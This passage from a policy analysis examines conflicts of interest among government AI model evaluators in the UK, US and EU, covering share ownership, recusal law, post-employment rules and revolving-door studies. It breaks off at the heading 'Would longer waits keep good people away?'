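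The cluster may also influence the budget. British ministers had a leading developer in their capital, which may have made them more interested in frontier AI and more willing to pay for an institute. If so, London's AI industry enlarged the team partly through politics, and treating budget and cluster size as rival explanations would understate the cluster's effect. A strong local industry does not always bring a large budget. The Bay Area's developers are far more important to the American economy than DeepMind is to Britain's, yet Congress gives the US centre much less money than the British institute receives.

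The best test would be to move one government's team to another city without changing its pay or hiring rules. Britain came close with its San Francisco office, which gave the institute access to a larger pool of relevant researchers but seems to have added few people to the team. The test is imperfect because British pay is much less competitive in San Francisco than in London. Still, it suggests that being near more researchers helps little when the salary is too low for the local market.

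## Conflicts of interest when evaluators arrive from developers

A researcher who leaves a frontier developer to test models for a government brings the experience that evaluation teams find hardest to get. They may also have shares in the company, friends on its staff, a low opinion of its rivals and knowledge of its secrets. Governments have long-standing rules about money and former employers, but almost none about rivalry or secrets.

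### How a conflict could change a test

Even a carefully planned test leaves room for judgement. The UK institute fixes its tasks and scoring rules in advance but leaves the final prompts and settings open, so evaluators must decide when to stop improving them. Stopping early usually lowers the model's score, which makes the model look safer. This can happen without anyone cheating, because people tend to question an unwelcome result more than a welcome one.

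Owning shares in a developer gives an evaluator a direct reason to welcome good news about it. If someone on the top US federal salary of $197,200 owns $2 million of a developer's stock, a 10% fall in the price costs them slightly more than a year's pay. Developers use test results to defend their business. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its two most advanced models, Straight Arrow News reports in *Third AI leader out in a year as Trump's China AI fight reignites*. The department lifted the controls about two weeks later. Anthropic said at the time that the US centre's researchers had tested its safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong", according to a statement quoted in Mitchell's Daily Signal article *SCOOP*. The centre's tests seem to have had little influence on the government's decisions, according to Transformer,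 but a shareholder on the team would still have had a reason to agree with Anthropic.

Loyalty to a former employer can bias an evaluator who has no financial stake in it. The evaluator may accept a former colleague's explanation for a bad score, or give an old team an extra week to fix a fault. An evaluator who dislikes a former employer's rival might spend ten days trying to break the rival's model and two days on everyone else's. A comparison of the models would then mostly reflect the evaluator's effort.

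Confidential knowledge is harder to classify because it is also part of what makes the recruit useful. A person who helped build a model's safeguards may know where they fail. They could break that model in an hour, while an equally weak model from another company passes. A confidentiality agreement might stop them from explaining the attack to their new colleagues, who then could not check it or try it on other models.

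| Conflict | Result | Timing | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in a developer | too little effort to find dangerous abilities | delay to bad news while the evaluator still owns shares | omission of findings that could lower the price |
| Loyalty to former colleagues | acceptance of their excuses for a bad score | extra time for them to fix faults | softer wording |
| Hostility to rivals | unusual effort to break a rival's model | a rushed finding just before the rival's launch | too much weight on failures |
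| Confidential knowledge | an attack on a weakness that outsiders could not know about | faster success against one company's model | a method the evaluator may not describe |

There is no public case of a government model evaluator changing a result for any of these reasons. That is only mildly reassuring, since outsiders rarely see the transcripts, settings or drafts.

### What an American recruit has to do

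Suppose a researcher leaves a developer for the US centre while holding $2 million of the developer's shares. She first discloses her own and her family's finances so that an ethics official can compare them with her planned work. Disclosure lets the official see a conflict and decide what to do about it, but doesn't remove the conflict.

Section 208 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime for a federal evaluator to work "personally and substantially" on a particular matter in which she knows she has a financial interest. The law also counts the interests of her spouse, her minor children, any organisation she serves as a director or employee, and any company with which she is negotiating about a job. A wilful violation can bring up to five years in prison.

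Small holdings are exempt. The Office of Government Ethics' *Exemption Amendments Under 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)* (2002) raised the limit from $5,000 to $15,000, and under the Code of Federal Regulations the exemption covers only publicly traded stock. Someone with $10,000 of Anthropic stock therefore could not use this exemption until the company went public in November 2026, but can now. An agency can set a stricter limit. The office that supervises national banks, for example, bars certain employees from owning any shares in commercial banks. The US centre has a good case for doing the same with developers' shares, because it tests so few companies.

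Her agency could also grant a waiver, but the official who appoints her would have to decide in writing, before she began the work, that her interest was too small to be likely to affect it. For a member of an advisory committee, the official can instead decide that the government's need for the person outweighs the conflict, a much easier test to meet. Waivers can extend beyond minor cases. David Sacks, an investor who advised the White House on AI, obtained them to keep stakes in AI companies, according to The Slop's *Sacks Out Silicon Valley Loses White House Advocate*, which cites TechCrunch.

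Our recruit, with $2 million in shares, would probably have to sell. Before selling, she should ask for a certificate of divestiture, which lets her postpone the tax on a sale made to avoid a conflict. Under section 1043 of Title 26 of the U.S. Code, she has 60 days after the sale to buy permitted investments, such as Treasury bonds or diversified funds. If the shares cost her $50,000, her gain is $1.95 million, and at a federal rate of 23.8% she would normally owe about $464,000. If she reinvests the full $2 million, she owes nothing yet. If she reinvests only $1.5 million, she owes tax on the other $500,000, or $119,000. She pays the postponed tax when she sells the new investments.

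The tax rule excludes special government employees, the part-time experts whom some reformers want to recruit from industry. It also does not help with shares that a developer has promised an evaluator but not yet handed over, because she cannot sell shares she does not own. She would have to give them up, get a waiver or stay out of tests of the developer's models.

An evaluator who has sold her shares in a former employer is still connected to it. *Personal and business relationships* (2025), section 2635.502 of Title 5 of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires her to consider whether a reasonable person would question her impartiality in any matter involving the company. If so, she must stay out of that matter for one year from the day she resigned, unless the agency authorises her to take part. Her reputation for honesty is not a factor in these decisions.

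The rule applies to matters "involving specific parties", typically a legal proceeding or a distinct transaction between identified parties (Code of Federal Regulations, 2021). A test of a named company's model, under an agreement with that company, almost certainly qualifies, but writing a general standard for cyber tests would not. Our recruit could therefore build tools and tasks for every model from her first day, as long as she did not help judge her old employer's model.

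The agency can authorise her to do more if the government's need for her outweighs the damage to public confidence. It may consider, among other factors, how hard it would be to give the work to someone else. The regulation gives the example of a new employee at the Securities and Exchange Commission, who probably should not investigate insider trading at the brokerage they have just left but might review one of its routine filings. By the same reasoning, an ethics official might let the recruit rerun a standard test on her old employer's model, but should be much more reluctant to let her decide whether its safeguards are good enough for release.

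A payment from the developer could extend the wait from one year to two. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Extraordinary payments from former employers* disqualifies an employee for two years from matters involving a company that gave them an extraordinary payment before they joined the government. Broadly, this means a payment of more than $10,000 that the company chose to make after learning about the government job, outside its normal pay arrangements. Such a payment could keep someone on a two-year appointment from working on that company's models for almost the whole appointment.

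Marriage could keep an evaluator from working on a developer's models for even longer. If her husband works for OpenAI, the impartiality rule covers the company for as long as he works there, and section 208 covers his shares. This may be quite a common obstacle in San Francisco, where many AI researchers live with other AI researchers.

The rules deal poorly with rivalry between developers. When a former OpenAI employee tests an Anthropic model, the former-employer provision does not normally apply, because OpenAI is not a party to the test. The evaluator can still raise the concern under a general clause. The regulation's example for that clause is a defence official who is testing a jet engine and whose lifelong best friend runs the division that makes it. Such a friendship is fairly easy to recognise, but few people would report themselves for disliking a competitor.

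### British and European rules

British rules rely more on managers' judgement. The Civil Service Management Code requires officials to declare any shares or business interests, their own or their close family's, that they could further through their job. The department can then tell them to keep the holdings, sell them or change how they are managed. The code sets no fixed monetary threshold or standard one-year recusal for people arriving from industry.

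The UK institute follows its department's general conflict-of-interest policy and does not appear to have published a separate one for researchers. In October 2023, Munby (2023), then the senior official at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), told a House of Lords committee that the institute's predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, was subject to the same conflict-of-interest procedures as the rest of the department. The registers that DSIT (2024) publishes cover members of boards and committees and people whom ministers appoint directly, so an outsider cannot find out whether an engineer who tested a Google model owns Google shares.

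The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious science, also limits what it publishes about its members' interests. Members disclose personal shareholdings, but the agency does not publish them, according to its *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests* (2025). The register also lists ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, as vice-chair of the UK institute's external advisory board.

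Clifford's case shows that recusal may not satisfy critics. He took a job at Anthropic in 2026 and planned to remain chair of ARIA. The company promised he would stay out of any matter involving it, according to MLex's *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict*. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee still objected to the "clear conflict of interest". Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* reports that he announced his resignation the following week, though he agreed to stay until 6 November while the government looked for a replacement. Recusal is much harder to define for a chair than for a junior evaluator, because a chair sets the agency's direction and it is hard to list in advance every decision that might affect one company.

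The EU's Staff Regulations bar officials from handling matters in which a personal interest could impair their independence. Recruiters must also check candidates for such interests before hiring, and officials may not hold stakes in companies under their institution's authority that are large enough to compromise them. These duties also apply to temporary and contract staff, including most of the technologists at the AI Office. They matter more in Brussels than in London because the AI Office is a regulator that can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. Like Britain, the EU has no standard one-year recusal for new recruits.

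### What Ian Hogarth gave up

Britain's best-documented case is that of Hogarth, an investor who became chair of the taskforce in June 2023. In *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, the UK government promised that he would sell his personal holdings in companies that build foundation models or safety tools for them. Four months later, Munby refused to publish the full agreement because it was commercially sensitive. The department added a declaration for him to its public registers in October 2024, 16 months after his appointment.

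The current version, DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, records that Hogarth sold his shares in Anthropic and in two smaller companies within the taskforce's scope, Conjecture and Lakera. He also sold his stake in Faculty, an AI company that the department did not consider in scope. He arranged to receive no personal gain from his shares in Stability AI, which makes image-generating models. He agreed to stay out of purchasing decisions involving companies in which he had an interest, and not to share what he learned as chair with his outside businesses. He continued to work for his investment firm, Plural, but not on its decisions about companies directly within the institute's scope.

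He sold the shares at their value in June 2023, when he became chair, regardless of what they were worth at the time of the sale. This was sensible, because receiving the market price months later would have given him a reason to help AI companies in the meantime. The size of his Anthropic stake, the buyer and the proceeds are not public, so outsiders cannot calculate what the sale cost him.

It was probably a lot. The Star puts Anthropic's value at about $4 billion at the start of 2023. According to the Associated Press, the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading in November 2026, or about 437 times as much. The table applies that increase to invented stakes. Early shareholders own a smaller fraction of a company each time it issues new shares, so the last column assumes this dilution halved their share.

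| Value of stake in early 2023 | Value in November 2026, before dilution | If dilution halved the stake |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $4.4 million | $2.2 million |
| $50,000 | $21.9 million | $10.9 million |
| $100,000 | $43.8 million | $21.9 million |
| $200,000 | $87.5 million | $43.8 million |

Ignoring dilution, the $200,000 stake would have grown to almost the UK institute's annual budget. In the New York Times interview that The Star reprinted, Hogarth called the choice "expensive" and mentioned his mortgage, but he thought it was right.

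Few future recruits will give up gains on that scale. If Anthropic grew another 437 times from $1.75 trillion, it would be worth several times the world's annual output. Its shares now trade publicly, so employees can sell them more easily once any restrictions on their sales have ended. Staff at young private companies face a choice closer to Hogarth's, because their shares are hard to sell and could still grow enormously in value.

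### The removal of Collin Burns

Burns had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic before the Commerce Department chose him in April 2026 to lead the US centre. He did not stay, and there are two accounts of why.

In the first, the White House forced him out. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* relays a Washington Post report that officials asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Straight Arrow News also attributes his departure to his Anthropic ties and says it came after four days.

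The Commerce Department described an ordinary change of plan. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department picked Chris Fall while Burns was still being onboarded. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve. The Daily Signal, which published the article, later withdrew a line saying Burns would leave the centre, perhaps because it no longer thought he had properly joined.

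Both descriptions of the timing could be true, since a new director may spend the first four days on paperwork. The accounts differ mainly on the motive, and the first is more convincing. Anthropic was in an open dispute with the administration after refusing the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the defence secretary had declared the company a supply-chain risk. Burns's previous employer was presumably on his résumé, so it is a little odd that anyone had to "realise" where he had worked. Perhaps Commerce knew and the White House did not.

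If the worry had been bias towards Anthropic, Burns could have taken the usual steps of selling any shares and leaving tests of Anthropic's models to a deputy for a year. This would have been awkward for a director, but much less disruptive than losing him. The case looks more like political hostility to a company than an attempt to manage a conflict of interest, especially since Sacks had received waivers for actual investments. It also gives other former Anthropic staff a reason to doubt that a federal job would last.

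### Paul Christiano, in 2024 and 2026

The first dispute over Christiano was about his beliefs. In March 2024, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* cited at least two anonymous sources who said staff at NIST had threatened to resign over his expected appointment. The staff objected to his links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to help others, and with longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future, because they feared these ideas would compromise the institute's objectivity. One source also alleged that the agency had rushed his hiring.

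Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists sympathised with the scientists' unease but replied that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for the work the president had ordered on chemical, biological and nuclear risks. NIST (2024) announced Christiano's role in April, and he served under two administrations.

The critics' concern about priorities was reasonable, since someone who mainly fears catastrophe may choose different tests from someone who mainly fears discrimination or fraud. But this is a disagreement about what the centre should study, and the impartiality rule explicitly does not require people to step aside because of their moral views. A team can address the disagreement by having people with different views choose and review the tests. If governments excluded everyone with strong opinions about AI risk, they would lose many of the people willing to take a large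 pay cut to work on it.

A more ordinary conflict arose in September 2026, when Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI and owns a large stake in it. He remained a senior technical adviser at the US centre. The foundation's announcement says that in this role he will recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and from "all model evaluations". (Financial News (2026) describes the recusal more narrowly, as covering government work related to OpenAI.)

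Broad recusal makes sense under section 208. As a director of the foundation, Christiano must treat its financial interests as his own, and a damaging finding about Anthropic or Google could help OpenAI. But broad recusal also has a considerable drawback. Christiano started the testing group that became METR, so evaluation is where a small centre would most want his advice.

Financial rules do not cover friendships such as his. Financial News, citing the Financial Times, reports that he and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, were close enough in the mid-2010s to live together. Nothing suggests that the friendship influenced a test. Such connections are common among people who entered a small field early, and a rule excluding everyone with an old friend at a developer would leave very few experienced evaluators in San Francisco.

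### Borrowed staff and interested donors

A borrowed official may have no shares and no past job at a developer, yet come from an organisation whose donor has invested in one. The clearest dispute concerns White House policy staff rather than model evaluators. Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) traces the chain of money:

1. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, which raised $124 million.
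2. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, were the main funders of Open Philanthropy, a charitable foundation now called Coefficient Giving.
3. Open Philanthropy gave $97 million between 2019 and 2021 to CSET, the Georgetown University research centre, and provided nearly all its funding.
4. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, joined the White House in 2021 and brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET, on loan from Georgetown.
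5. Buchanan helped design limits on exports of advanced chips to China, and Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep such controls.

Senator Ted Cruz argued in 2024 that fellows on such loans could shape policy to benefit "their organizations' funders and not the American people". Buchanan replied that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He added that both Biden and Trump had used the same law to bring in AI experts.

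The evidence that Moskovitz influenced policy is weak. Georgetown paid Buchanan's salary, but the government reimbursed the university every month, so the donor was not effectively paying a federal official. Chip controls also have an obvious national-security rationale, which Buchanan could have accepted whoever funded his university. The Washington Examiner acknowledges that donors often support people who already agree with them.

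That last point does not fully answer Cruz. If a donor funds careers on one side of a debate, the government will find more experts from that side when it needs to borrow some, even if each is sincere. The effect reaches journalism too. Transformer, which has argued for a stronger US centre, discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

An evaluation team could ask borrowed staff to name their employer's largest donors and any stakes those donors are known to hold in developers. This would take about an hour and exclude nobody. Dustin Moskovitz went beyond disclosure in 2025, when he moved his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million by then, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. He can no longer profit from the stake personally, but his charity, which funds AI policy work, now benefits when Anthropic does well.

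### Do strict rules exclude the only qualified people?

Some of the best evaluators have worked at developers, and a strict conflict-of-interest rule could deter them from joining or leave them with no work they are allowed to do. Requiring people to sell their shares does not always deter them, as Hogarth's case shows, but he was a wealthy investor, not a researcher with most of his savings in one company. There is also no record of people who decided not to apply after reading the ethics rules.

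The opposite worry is that a small team will hire these experts and then be unable to use them. Whether the team can use them depends on where they worked, how long the recusal lasts and how much it covers. Suppose a team has 12 people with large-model experience, about as many as the US centre can afford, and all came from developers. If each stays two years and arrivals are evenly spread, six are in their first year at any time.

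| Recusal rule | Where the 12 came from | Unavailable to test one of those developers | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former employer, one year | three developers equally | 2 | 10 |
| Former employer, two years | three developers equally | 4 | 8 |
| Former employer, one year | all from the developer under test | 6 | 6 |
| All model evaluations, one year | any mix | 6 | 6 |
| Former employer, two years | all from the developer under test | 12 | 0 |

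A team with a mixed background could therefore work quite easily under the American one-year rule. On average, a sixth of its experts would have to sit out any one test, and they could work on other models in the meantime. But if the 12 experts cover cyber, biology, chemistry and agents, with three people in each, two recusals in the same subject would leave one person to run the test and nobody qualified to check it. The share recused would also be higher in a new team, because everyone would be in their first year.

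The UK institute can more easily reassign evaluators who have conflicts. If about 50 of its technical staff have large-model experience, it can usually take one off a test and still have others with the skills to run it. Several of its early leaders came from universities, so they had not recently worked for a developer whose models they might have to test, although a professor may have consulting fees or research money from one.

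In a small talent cluster, recusals can leave too few experienced evaluators to test a local developer's models, a problem that large clusters mostly avoid. An experienced recruit in Toronto is fairly likely to come from Cohere, and one in Paris from Mistral or Google DeepMind. South Korea has six evaluators, of whom perhaps three need large-model experience. If two of those three had just left LG AI Research, a one-year recusal would leave only one of them to test the company's next model. The other two could still test American models, but the case for a Korean team rests largely on testing Korean developers.

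On balance, governments should be strict about evaluators' shares in developers and more flexible about their former jobs. Evaluators can sell their shares, and tax deferral makes this easier. Because they can't undo a past job or forget a company's secrets, governments should handle those conflicts by limiting what one person can decide. A former OpenAI engineer could write tasks for every developer's models from the first week, while someone else runs them on OpenAI's models and signs the report. If the team has nobody else, the agency can authorise the engineer to help and ask its British or American counterpart to repeat the most important part of the test.

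## Conflicts of interest when evaluators leave for developers

When a government recruits evaluators in a city with many AI companies, those companies later offer jobs to many of them. A red-teamer who leaves the UK institute and wants similar work in London at higher pay will probably apply to Google DeepMind, Anthropic or OpenAI, and may already have tested models from all three. The same is true in San Francisco. An evaluator in Brussels would have to move to join a leading developer, which makes leaving a little less tempting, but many of the EU's evaluators have already moved once for work.

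When staff stay only a short time, some of them are always about to look for another job. If people stay two years and arrive at a steady rate, a quarter of them, or 25 in a technical team of 100, are in their last six months at any time. The two-year appointments that the UK institute made in 2025 end during 2027, so some of its best-paid staff may soon be testing models from companies they hope to join.

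### Two predictions about officials who want a job

An official who hopes to work for a company may go easy on it to avoid annoying a future employer. But the official may instead be strict, because a strict and competent official is worth hiring. deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes*, call the first prediction "rent seeking" and the second "human capital".

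The predictions differ because they rest on different assumptions about what employers pay for. A company that wants influence over an agency will look for someone with friends there and no record of causing trouble, while one that wants expertise will look for the person who found the most faults. In an economic model that deHaan and colleagues cite, officials choose whether to spend their time learning the technical work or building connections.

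Strict rules can also reflect a conflict of interest, because officials who expect to sell their knowledge of the rules have a reason to make them complicated. In AI, an evaluator could design a test so complicated that developers had to hire its designer to understand their scores.

### Evidence from bank regulators, lawyers and patent examiners

Evidence from bank regulation mostly counts against the idea that regulators go easy on firms that might hire them. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) uses about 34,000 career histories of current and former US bank regulators, collected from a professional networking site. It measures enforcement by counting the most severe formal actions against banks, such as cease-and-desist orders, in each state and year. More regulators left for private jobs when enforcement was strict, which is the opposite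 of what we would expect if banks rewarded leniency.

This evidence is indirect because it tracks groups, not individual decisions. A bank in trouble with its regulator may urgently need someone who understands the regulator but could still prefer the most lenient candidate. Lucca and colleagues call their test "naïve to some extent", and the economist John Cochrane (2014) welcomed the study as a first step.

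The figures on how long people stay are more reliable. About 88% of those who became bank regulators in 1988 stayed at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later. Better-educated staff left sooner, and more people left during booms. A government evaluation team should expect the same problem during an AI boom.

deHaan and colleagues looked at individual cases. They traced 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases over false accounting, brought by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial-markets regulator, between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers later joined private law firms. The study measured strictness by the damages the SEC won, whether the lawyer referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether the charges named the company's chief executive.

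SEC lawyers who left for firms that often defend clients against the agency had been stricter enforcers while at the SEC. When the future employer ranked at the 75th percentile for such defense work instead of the 50th, damages were 28% higher, and the chief executive was 7.4% more likely to face charges. But some enforcement outcomes were weaker when these lawyers worked in Washington, close to senior officials, or when they joined firms that already employed many former SEC staff.

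The study could not include cases that the SEC decided not to bring, where a favour would be easiest to hide. The lawyers also joined firms that defend accused companies, whereas a model evaluator would join the company whose product they had tested. In a smaller sample, deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between lawyers who had come from private firms and other lawyers, which is mildly reassuring about evaluators recruited from developers.

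In *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, Shive and Forster (2017) studied executives at US financial firms from 2001 to 2015. When a firm hired a former regulator, its share price rose by 0.6% on average, after adjusting for the industry. The recruits were probably there to manage risk rather than to win favours, because in the following quarter the firm's debt fell and its firm-specific share-price volatility fell by about 7.5% of its average. They also found little sign of lighter enforcement in the two years before or after the hire. They could count only published enforcement actions, so they conclude that any exchange of favours was "not flagrant".

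*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) matched more than a million US patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms, mostly law firms, that later hired those examiners. Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to their future employers. Those patents received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, which suggests that the examiners had approved weaker applications.

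This is the most convincing of the four studies because it compares how the same examiner treated different firms. The patent office also assigns applications almost at random within each technical field, so examiners could not pick good applications from firms they liked.

It is also the most relevant study on talent clusters. Examiners were 6.2% to 11% more generous to other firms in the same ZIP code as the one that eventually hired them. They also favoured firms near their old university, where many of them later moved, while examiners who stayed at the patent office showed no such pattern. The leniency was greatest in years when firms were hiring. So an official may favour a group of local employers without any offer or agreement, because one of them might have a job later.

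A study of the whole federal workforce also suggests that the prospect of an industry job makes regulators more lenient. Federal staff whose basic pay reaches a threshold ($172,400 in 2021) may not contact their old agency on a new employer's behalf for a year after leaving. In *Closing the Revolving Door*, Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023) found salaries clustered just below the threshold in 33 agencies. They estimate that 49% of staff in those agencies gave up pay, about $6,400 on average, to avoid the restriction. The SEC was exempt until late 2013. After the restriction took effect there, lawyers paid above the threshold had less to gain from leaving and brought more enforcement actions.

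These results may differ because some officials' work is more visible than others'. A large SEC case is public, and winning it impresses other lawyers, whereas rejecting a patent application impresses few people and annoys the firm that filed it. Supervisors also approve most of a junior examiner's decisions with little scrutiny, according to Tabakovic and Wollmann. If this explanation is right, job prospects encourage strictness when good work is visible and leniency when decisions are small and unchecked.

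### What carries over to teams that cannot fine anyone

Model evaluation has some of both. Breaking a model's safeguards is difficult, and the developer's safety staff will notice and probably admire a red-teamer who does it. The developer also benefits from learning of the weakness before release, whereas a strict SEC lawyer only harms the company being sued. The hope of a job should therefore make evaluators try harder to find faults, at least when they report them privately.

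The conflict is stronger when evaluators publish their results, because a damaging report could drive away the developer's customers or bring government restrictions. An evaluator who hopes to work for the developer might therefore test a model thoroughly but understate its problems in the report. Nobody has studied whether this happens. Like patent examiners, evaluators also make many small decisions that outsiders cannot easily see, such as how long to keep improving a prompt during a test.

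The percentages from these studies should not be applied to AI evaluators. Patent examiners can choose from many law firms, but only a few companies train frontier models, so an evaluator who offends one of them loses access to a larger share of the best jobs. But experienced evaluators are scarce, and a developer that turned away a very good one out of resentment would hurt itself.

The UK institute and the US centre cannot fine developers, so a lenient evaluator has less to offer them. But both depend on developers' willingness to grant access, which can discourage criticism even among staff who never want to work in industry. In September 2026, Ruberry reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the British institute. The White House's request that developers hold models back may have been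 the reason. The EU AI Office can impose fines, so its staff's position is closer to that of the SEC's lawyers.

Departing evaluators also take confidential information with them. Someone who has tested models from three developers and then joins one of them knows the weaknesses of the other two developers' models. Confidentiality agreements forbid sharing this knowledge, but the evaluator can't forget it when deciding which attack to try or which safeguard to build. Developers who expect evaluators to join a rival may become less willing to give them models with the safeguards off.

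### Who has moved to a developer

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, left in February 2025 and joined Anthropic later that year to lead its work on socially beneficial uses of AI. She did not test models herself, and directors often leave after a change of administration. Paul Christiano's seat on the OpenAI Foundation's board links a developer more closely to testing, although he did not leave the US centre to take it. Neither appointment is evidence that anyone made a test easier.

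The moves from the EU AI Office to the UK institute in 2025 were between two evaluation teams, so they don't raise this conflict.

The best-documented British moves to a developer are those of political figures rather than model evaluators. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), which used to advise on jobs taken after leaving government, published an *Advice Letter* (2025) on Liam Booth-Smith, a former Downing Street chief of staff who was joining Anthropic's external affairs team. It published another on Rishi Sunak, whose government had founded the institute and who became a senior adviser to Anthropic.

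Public records would probably miss most evaluators who moved. DSIT, the department that runs the UK institute, publishes a list of leavers that covers only senior civil servants and advisers of similar rank. The list does show how quickly people can move. DSIT (2026) records that its head of AI incubation left on 31 March 2026 and started as an AI engineer at the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, on 13 April. A research engineer who moved from the UK institute to Google DeepMind just as quickly might not appear in any public record.

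The institute could fix this without naming anyone by publishing how many technical staff leave each year and how many of them go to developers, universities, other public bodies and elsewhere. The US centre and the EU AI Office could do the same.

### Matt Clifford and ARIA

The largest British dispute about a move to a developer was over Matt Clifford's plan to keep chairing ARIA while working for Anthropic. ARIA funds research and does not evaluate AI models. Clifford had also been Keir Starmer's adviser on AI opportunities, according to Chemistry World's *Aria chair steps aside after conflict of interest concerns over role*.

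On 4 September 2026, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister. Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), described Clifford's new job as a global lobbying role. She asked what assessment the government had made, how it would protect commercially valuable information, and whether any conflict could be too serious for recusal to resolve. Clifford resigned two days later.

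Liam Byrne, chair of the Business and Trade Committee, wrote on 7 September to ask the government to publish its assessments and to say whether it would review the rules on moves from senior public posts to large technology companies (*Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA*, 2026).

McDonald (2026), the science minister, answered Onwurah on 18 September. Officials had learned of Clifford's plan on 31 July and agreed on safeguards in August. The public heard about the job on 2 September, so the government had known for 33 days. For the period until 6 November, when Clifford was due to leave, McDonald set out stricter terms:

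- ARIA would agree no partnerships with Anthropic.
- Clifford would stay out of decisions about the wider AI sector that might give Anthropic a disproportionate benefit.
- He would not use information from ARIA to help the company, or use his position to promote it.
- ARIA would report to the department every two weeks on how it had used these safeguards.

McDonald's reply answers the questions about process better than the question of principle. He described the safeguards but did not include the assessment itself or say when a conflict would be too serious to manage. He did ask officials to consider stronger procedures. The ban on partnerships was sensible because ARIA already licensed Anthropic's technology, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*.

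McDonald's letter covers only ARIA, not what happened to Clifford's role as vice-chair of the UK institute's advisory board, which matters more for model evaluation.

### What American law allows

American law mostly restricts what former officials say to the government, not where they work. An evaluator could leave the US centre on Friday and join Anthropic on Monday, even if she had spent the previous month testing Claude.

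The main law on these conflicts is section 207 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Service and the "Revolving Door" in Cabinet Departments* describes its lifetime ban on "switching sides". An evaluator who left for Anthropic could never represent the company before the government in the same matter involving specific parties that she had worked on, such as a dispute over a test of Claude. A two-year ban covers matters of this kind for which she was officially responsible in her last year in government, even if she did not work on them, so it mainly affects managers.

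The one-year ban for senior staff, which Kalmenovitz and colleagues studied, is broader because it covers contact with the old agency about any matter. But it would miss nearly all evaluators because it depends on basic pay, which excludes the supplement for expensive cities. In San Francisco, basic pay accounts for about $126,000 of the starting salary in the top ordinary federal grade. Even at the top step it would be about $164,000, below the 2021 threshold, which has risen since. If Congress lets the centre pay a few experts at executive rates, the ban could apply to them.

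Even when section 207 applies, it leaves three large gaps for technical staff:

- A former evaluator can advise colleagues behind the scenes. She could tell Anthropic's staff exactly how to answer the US centre, as long as they send the letter.
- An agency can let former staff give it purely scientific or technical information, and much of the contact between a developer and an evaluation team is technical.
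- The law does not stop her from using what she learned in government to improve the company's models, although confidentiality rules may.

Section 208, the conflict-of-interest law for serving officials, applies once an evaluator starts negotiating for a job with a developer, but not in the months before, when she may only be hoping for an offer.

### What British rules allow

British rules cover the new job itself. The Cabinet Office's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants*, in force since 13 October 2025, apply to senior civil servants for two years after they leave and to most others for one. Below the top grades, leavers have to apply for approval only in certain circumstances, for example if they dealt officially with the new employer in their last two years or have seen commercially sensitive information about its competitors. Nearly any UK institute evaluator who joined a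 developer would meet one of these conditions.

The department can then approve the job, delay it, forbid lobbying, keep the person away from particular work, or advise that the job is unsuitable. So an evaluator who knew a lot about OpenAI's safeguards might have to wait six months before joining Anthropic, or join at once but stay out of red-teaming for a while. This suits the problem much better than the American ban on lobbying, because few engineers want to lobby.

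The weaknesses are in how departments use these powers. For staff below the senior grades, the department that employed the evaluator makes the decision and does not normally publish it. It is unclear whether an engineer on £145,000 counts as the "equivalent" of a senior civil servant, because the rules do not specify whether this depends on pay or rank. There is also no criminal penalty comparable to section 207. *Revolving-doors shakeup* (Markson, 2025) reports that Eric Pickles, a former chair of ACOBA, called the old regulator "next to useless".

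The government has since abolished ACOBA and given its work on civil servants to the Civil Service Commission, which advises only on the most senior cases. In *Advising on exits* (2025), the Commission said that from 2026 it would also audit how departments handle applications from lower grades. That could show whether DSIT treats the institute's engineers consistently, if the audits look at enough of them.

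One part of the guidance is poorly suited to evaluators. The Cabinet Office treats a return to a former profession as a reason for less concern, since the person already had the relevant skills before joining government. That reasoning works for a lawyer returning to ordinary legal practice. But an engineer who returns to OpenAI after testing Anthropic's models has learned new secrets while in government, and may have hoped to return all along.

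The EU's Staff Regulations also require officials to report new jobs for two years after they leave, and the Commission can forbid a job or attach conditions. Because the AI Office can fine developers, it has more reason than the UK institute to restrict the jobs its former staff take.

### Would longer waits keep good people away?

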